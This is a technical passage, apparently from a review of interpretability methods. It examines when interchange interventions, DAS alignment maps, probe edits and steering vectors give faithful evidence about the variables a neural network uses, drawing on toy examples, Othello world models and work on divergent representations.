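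Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of such problems correctly. Mueller and colleagues could not locate the carry with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues succeeded at layer 20 with their richer map. Two further results are evidence against the explanation that the model has a carry variable that rotations are too simple to find.

The researchers first changed the expected effect of the carry information, so that it had to change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The map learned every one of these rules with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible algorithm for addition would use a carry to change the answer by 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in the normal way.

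They then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, and addition accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. If the model relied on this subspace to carry, we would expect many errors in problems that need a carry. Language models sometimes compensate for a deleted component, so the result isn't conclusive. The model may also have a real carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

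Sutter and colleagues only speculate that probes could have a similar problem. A probe for one property might find a direction that steers an unrelated output, and editing along that direction would suggest a false connection between the property and the output. Since probes, unlike DAS, aren't trained on outputs, this would require a coincidence or a correlation in the training data.

### Alignment maps without restrictions

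The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, including highly nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. As in DAS, the swaps insert only values that real inputs produce. The proof has five assumptions:

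1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always have different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already answers every input correctly.

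These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show, for example, that the second almost certainly holds in a newly initialised transformer if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof relies on the fact that a hidden state identifies the input, so a complex enough map can compute from it anything that the algorithm would compute from the input. The map stores the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the other information in the rest. After a swap, it computes what the algorithm would output and converts the coordinates back into a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

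This proves only that such a map exists. To see whether training can find one, the researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network and tested it on the equality task of Geiger and colleagues. With rotations, IIA for the two equalities again fell sharply in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even in networks with random weights.

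The results for language models were more extreme. On a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the largest began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map still scored close to 100% throughout the largest model's training. The fifth assumption thus seems to matter little in practice, perhaps because test pairs rarely match an input with itself.

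Rotations did much worse on the untrained language models. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the rotations' IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes the rotation results look more informative, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally.

Even rotations can find structure in a network that has not learned the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues note that Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on random networks, and that such tests, like the one Arora and colleagues ran on Pythia-1b, sometimes give scores above chance. An untrained network's score is therefore a useful baseline for how much the rotation can achieve by itself. A score of 0.9 in a trained network is much weaker evidence if a rotation also scores 0.8 in a random one.

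### When a linear swap finds too little

If we allow only linear maps, we can miss variables that a network uses. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and have to keep the whole sequence in a single hidden state. The smallest ones stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, rather than in a different direction. Larger ones had linear representations.

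A simplified version shows why this defeats a linear swap. Suppose a network has to remember two symbols, each of them +1 or −1, and stores them in a single number:

h = 10 × (first symbol) + (second symbol)

The network can recover both symbols. The sign of h gives the first, and subtracting 10 times that symbol leaves the second. If the base has the symbols +1 and −1, h is 9, and if the source has −1 and +1, h is −9. Swapping only the first symbol should give −11. But there is only one direction to swap, and it carries over both symbols, so the result is −9. IIA would suggest that the network has no separate first symbol, although it stores and uses one.

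A linear subspace swap can still work on some curved representations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle fits in a plane, so a two-dimensional linear swap can transfer all of it. But in the recurrent code, the symbols share the same direction, so adding dimensions to the swap can't separate them.

If rotations fail and a nonlinear map succeeds, the network may encode the variable nonlinearly, or the map may have computed the variable itself. This is the dilemma in the title of the 2025 paper, and IIA can't resolve it. The dilemma arises for both the third layer of the equality network and the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. For the carry variable, the additional tests cast doubt on the map.

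### Checks on a successful swap

*Whole-vector swaps* are the simplest check. If replacing the whole vector at a site has no effect, the network is unlikely to use the property there, and a large effect from swapping a subspace needs another explanation. This check reveals the misleading results in Case B and the GPT-2 MLP. It should also do so for the gender rule, since "The woman next to the counter" already calls for a singular verb. It is less useful for the carry variable, because swapping the whole hidden state at the end of an addition problem may transfer much of the source's answer. A change from 91 to 29 would then be little evidence about carrying.

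Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the main hidden state rather than inside an MLP, because everything that later layers receive at that position passes through it. This avoids the problem they found in GPT-2. But both parasite features in Pythia-1b and Llama-3.1-8B came from the main hidden state, so a whole-vector comparison and other tests are still needed.

*Control tasks* measure how well the method does when there is nothing to find. For the carry variable, the control is changing a sum by 7. For grammar, it was the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". A randomly initialised network can serve as a control for any task. A high control score shows that the researcher needs evidence other than the success of the swap, though it doesn't prove the original finding wrong.

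Testing on *held-out inputs* is a good way to detect maps that have memorised their training examples. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps had almost perfect IIA on new sentences with familiar names, but low IIA on names that had not appeared in training. A parasite feature can still pass such a test, because the two directions it joins may also work for new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map that made Llama-3.1-8B judge sentiment by whether the subject was entertainment or food, rather than by the adjectives. All the nouns and adjectives in the test were new, but the swap still made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Tests need to include pairs on which a real variable and a parasite would behave differently, such as pairs with the same value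 of the property.

*Ablation*, or deleting the subspace, tests whether the network needs it. Deleting only the learned direction can be misleading. In Case B, removing the component along the 45-degree direction from the singular state (−1, −3) leaves (1, −1), so the answer changes to "plural", although the network doesn't use number. Sutter and colleagues avoided this by deleting the entire plane containing the discriminative and steering directions. Even then, a large drop in accuracy would not show that the variable is real, because the network may need the steering direction for something else. The test requires a task that the network can perform, so it can't be used for the gender rule.

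An *intervention landscape* shows more directly whether the direction that separates the classes of input also changes the output. Sutter and colleagues moved hidden states to points throughout the two-dimensional space their map had found, recorded how the output changed at each point, and marked where the original inputs lay. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry variable, both classes of input lay in a region where the output didn't change, because the classes were separated along one diagonal of the space and the output changed along the other.

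The two-number network has the same patterns. Its output changes where a crosses zero. In Case A, the plural state (1, 3) and the singular state (−1, −3) lie on opposite sides of that line. In Case B, (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) lie on the same side, and only an edit moves the state across. But most points in such a landscape are far from any real input, so the regions show how later layers respond to states they may never normally receive.

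## Whether the network could produce the edited state

The most common objection to probe counterfactuals is that the network might not produce the edited state for any input. If it never does, its response to the edit may reveal little about how it normally works. Interchange interventions insert values from real inputs, but in most cases this only partly avoids the problem.

Taken literally, the objection that the network could not produce the edited state applies to nearly every edit. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector to a language model's hidden states almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. Prompts are finite texts, so they produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift from one of these points has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. Choosing the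 vector to force a match at one position doesn't help, because the states diverge again at the next position.

An ordinary swap can also create a combination of hidden states that no single text produces. If the state for "authors" replaces the state for "author" at layer 6, the states for "near the senators" still carry information from "author". A swap avoids this problem completely only if it replaces the hidden states at every position in the layer, and such a swap is uninformative.

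Exactly matching a state that some input produces is therefore too strict a requirement. The proof doesn't establish how far an edited state is from the nearest natural one, and later layers may respond to two nearby states in the same way. A better requirement is that those layers respond to the edited state as they would to a natural one.

### What is new in an edited state

A whole-layer swap inserts a natural state. A swap of one component or subspace puts a natural value next to values from another input, and this combination may be new. With a probe edit, even the inserted value may be new. The two-number network, which reads only a, has examples of each:

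| Case | Edit to the singular state | Edited state | Does an input produce it? | Answer | Right conclusion about use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whole-vector swap | (1, 3) | Yes | "plural" | Yes |
| A | Swap along the a axis | (1, −3) | No | "plural" | Yes |
| A | Swap along the 36-degree direction | (3.16, 0) | No | "plural" | Yes |
| B | Swap along the 45-degree direction | (2, 0) | No | "plural" | No |
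| A | AlterRep along (1, 3) with α = 4 | (4, 12) | No | "plural" | Yes |
| A | AlterRep along b with α = 1 | (−1, 3) | No | "singular" | No |

Only the first of these states is natural, yet four of the six edits lead to the right conclusion. Even the ideal subspace swap, along the axis that the network reads, produces a state that no input produces. In Case A, the swap pairs a = 1 with b = −3, but on real inputs a = 1 always occurs with b = 3.

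The state (2, 0) is misleading because its value along the 45-degree direction comes from a real plural input and the rest comes from a real singular one, yet the combination sets a, the value the network reads, to 2. Every real input in Case B gives a = −1. Swapping in a realistic value along one direction can therefore produce an unrealistic value along the direction the network uses.

### Measuring the divergence

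Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far edited states are from natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. For comparison, they computed the same distance between two sets of natural states.

In tests, three methods all produced hidden states that were further from the natural ones than sets of natural states were from each other. The first method adds the difference between two average hidden states, the second replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is Boundless DAS, applied to the price-range task. The DAS result matters most here because its states diverged even though DAS takes its values from real inputs.

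Grant and colleagues also proved that swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce a divergent state unless the natural states have a special shape. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. If the source lies at (r, 0) from the centre and the base at (0, r), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Swaps always stay within the natural set only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Real properties are often correlated, so we shouldn't expect hidden states to fill such a box.

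### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it lies in the *behavioural null-space*, the set of changes that have no effect on what the later layers compute. The state (1, −3) in Case A is an example, because the network doesn't use b. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value. The swap may then combine values that never occur together, but the output is the same as long as the sign is the same.

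Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. A change may cancel out by the final layer but alter the layers in between, which matters if the claim is about how those layers work.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the kind under study. Grant and colleagues built a small network to demonstrate this. Its hidden state has four entries and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the units' total is above zero. The natural states are:

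- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The third unit adds the first two entries and subtracts the last two, so its input is never positive for these states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs class A, as intended. Only the third unit causes this change. For the second class B state, the same edit works through the first unit, which real class A inputs do activate. The output is class A in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from it which unit caused the change.

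A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited state leads to class A when a separate context value is at most 0.75 and to class C when it is higher. Natural states never lead to class C when that value is below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the side effect, and nobody can test every context.

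### Keeping edits close to natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they find natural states that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average them to get a target h_CL. The penalty is

L_CL = ½ |h̃ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(h̃, h_CL)

where h̃ is the edited state and the last term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The full loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε times this penalty. On the price-range task, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

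A second experiment used a small artificial task with ten classes and applied a version of the penalty only to the subspaces that DAS had learned. Training on the penalty alone reduced the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes from a different region of the hidden space, and divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in how well they worked there. Divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, though the evidence comes from a very simple network.

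The penalty would help with the misleading swap in Case B. Natural plural inputs in that case produce (−1, 3), for which the network answers "singular". No swap can both reach that state and produce "plural", so the two parts of the loss conflict, which alerts the researcher. If ε is small, however, training might still produce a state close to (2, 0). The penalty also requires natural states with the right combination of values. Grant and colleagues had to generate extra inputs to get these states for the price-range task, and no such states exist for two properties that always occur together.

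Even an average of natural states may not be natural. In the four-entry network, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three units output zero for it, so the network wouldn't assign it to class A. The same problem arises whenever natural states lie along a curve, since a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares moving a language model's hidden states in a straight line with moving them along the curve, where the goal is to shift the model's output from one distribution to another with a different mean. Moving in a straight line pushed the predictions well away from the intended family of distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a similar method, which moves along a surface fitted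 to the natural states.

Keeping edited states near natural ones reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't guarantee a faithful result. For example, the parasite features of Sutter and colleagues steer the output along a direction that the network already uses on real inputs.

### Othello boards that no game reaches

Some experiments deliberately go outside the natural distribution. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

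Nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues used a probe's gradient to edit the hidden state until it encoded a board with one square changed. They made these edits at the latest move, in five successive layers. One layer would probably not have been enough, because attention brings in information about the original board from earlier moves. In one game they illustrate, the disc's original colour reappeared in the layer after the first edit and stopped reappearing only after further edits.

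The test had 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. A board with an empty central square would be unreachable, for example, since the game starts with discs on all four central squares and never removes any. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

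A whole-vector swap could not produce an unreachable board, because no source game leads to one. A subspace swap could take the colour of a single square from another game, but the edited state would then combine parts that never occur together in a game. Restricting the experiment to states that arise in real games would have ruled out its most demanding test. The network had never seen an unreachable board in training, yet its predictions matched the legal Othello moves for those boards. Neither general damage to the hidden state nor memorised associations between familiar boards and moves would be likely to produce the right list of moves.

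A follow-up made the edit much simpler. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes performed poorly at telling black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99% in the later layers. They then added a probe's direction to the hidden state in each layer, without any gradient steps:

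| Edit | Average errors without an edit | Gradient edit through a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These results show that the network can choose its moves from the board encoding, but not that it always does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut for such positions, perhaps because most empty squares are then legal moves. Edits to the board encoding still worked in 1,000 late-game positions, averaging 0.11 errors. A successful edit therefore doesn't show how much the network relies on the encoding when nobody intervenes.

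### Erasing a disc and erasing grammatical number

Emptying a square in Othello is quite different from deleting grammatical number. "Empty" is one of the three values a square can have, and almost every position the network processes has empty squares. The rules also determine which moves are legal on the edited board, even if no game leads to it.

No English noun lacks grammatical number, so English has no rule for which verb should follow a subject without it. Canby and colleagues' completeness measure specifies what a probe should output after a deletion, but not what the language model should do. The nearest natural input may be a noun like "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and plural, but a state that leaves both readings open isn't necessarily the same as one without number. If deletion makes the verb predictions worse, the network probably needed something in the deleted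 subspace. But unlike the Othello edits, deletion gives us no specific prediction that could distinguish use of number from general damage.

After editing a state from singular to plural, a researcher can usually compare it with the state the plural sentence produces. If the edited state has no obvious counterpart, the researcher can look for an approximate one. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) proposes a way to convert an edited representation back into text, which could also reveal unintended changes.

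"No corresponding input" can mean either that the network never receives such an input, though the correct output is clear, or that no correct output exists. The second problem is more serious for a test of what the network uses.

### What the network does after the edit

Even a successful edit can reveal little about how a network normally works. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering vectors that restore a model's performance on a task after the task's examples have been scrambled. One vector made a Qwen model convert verbs to the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. For comparison, they used the hidden state that the model naturally reaches at the final position when the examples are correct.

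The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of inserting the natural states in that layer and all later ones:

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the natural state | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. As in Case B, a large artificial edit had an effect and the natural state didn't. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the right one, so the effect there was not specific to the task. The models may represent the task at other positions or build it up over several layers, and Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering worked well. Still, these edits did not work by recreating the natural state at that layer.

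A stricter test checks whether the network uses the edited value in later computation. Shih and colleagues trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed part of the state inside the network without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer usually changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the network towards a fixed answer.

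In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) extended this idea to a whole trajectory. Their network predicts the motion of two objects that can collide. They changed one component of an object's velocity by editing the network's 192-entry hidden state once, within a four-dimensional subspace. The network then had to predict the next 12 steps without new observations or further edits. To pass, it had to follow the path that a physics simulator gave for the new velocity and leave unaffected quantities alone. The edit also had to work better than no edit, a random edit of the same size, or an edit to the wrong object.

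Before testing the edit, Liu and Chen checked that the network predicted the right path when it received the new velocity as an ordinary observation. Otherwise, a failed edit might have meant only that the network could not predict that path at all. Edits in one or two dimensions failed, and four was the smallest number tested that passed. They then applied the same procedure, without further changes, to three newly trained networks. It passed in two. In the third, 97% of the edits met all the criteria in trajectories where the objects touched, but only 71% did where they did not touch.

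This is stronger evidence than a single changed prediction, because an error in the edited state could affect any of the later steps. It also doesn't require the edited state to match a natural one exactly. But the network's training included trajectories with sudden velocity changes, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle a situation as unfamiliar as an unreachable Othello board.

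When Liu and Chen shifted an object's position instead of its velocity, the predicted paths passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks used for development. The paths also passed in both controls, a random edit and no edit, so passing the test was not evidence that the networks used the inserted position.
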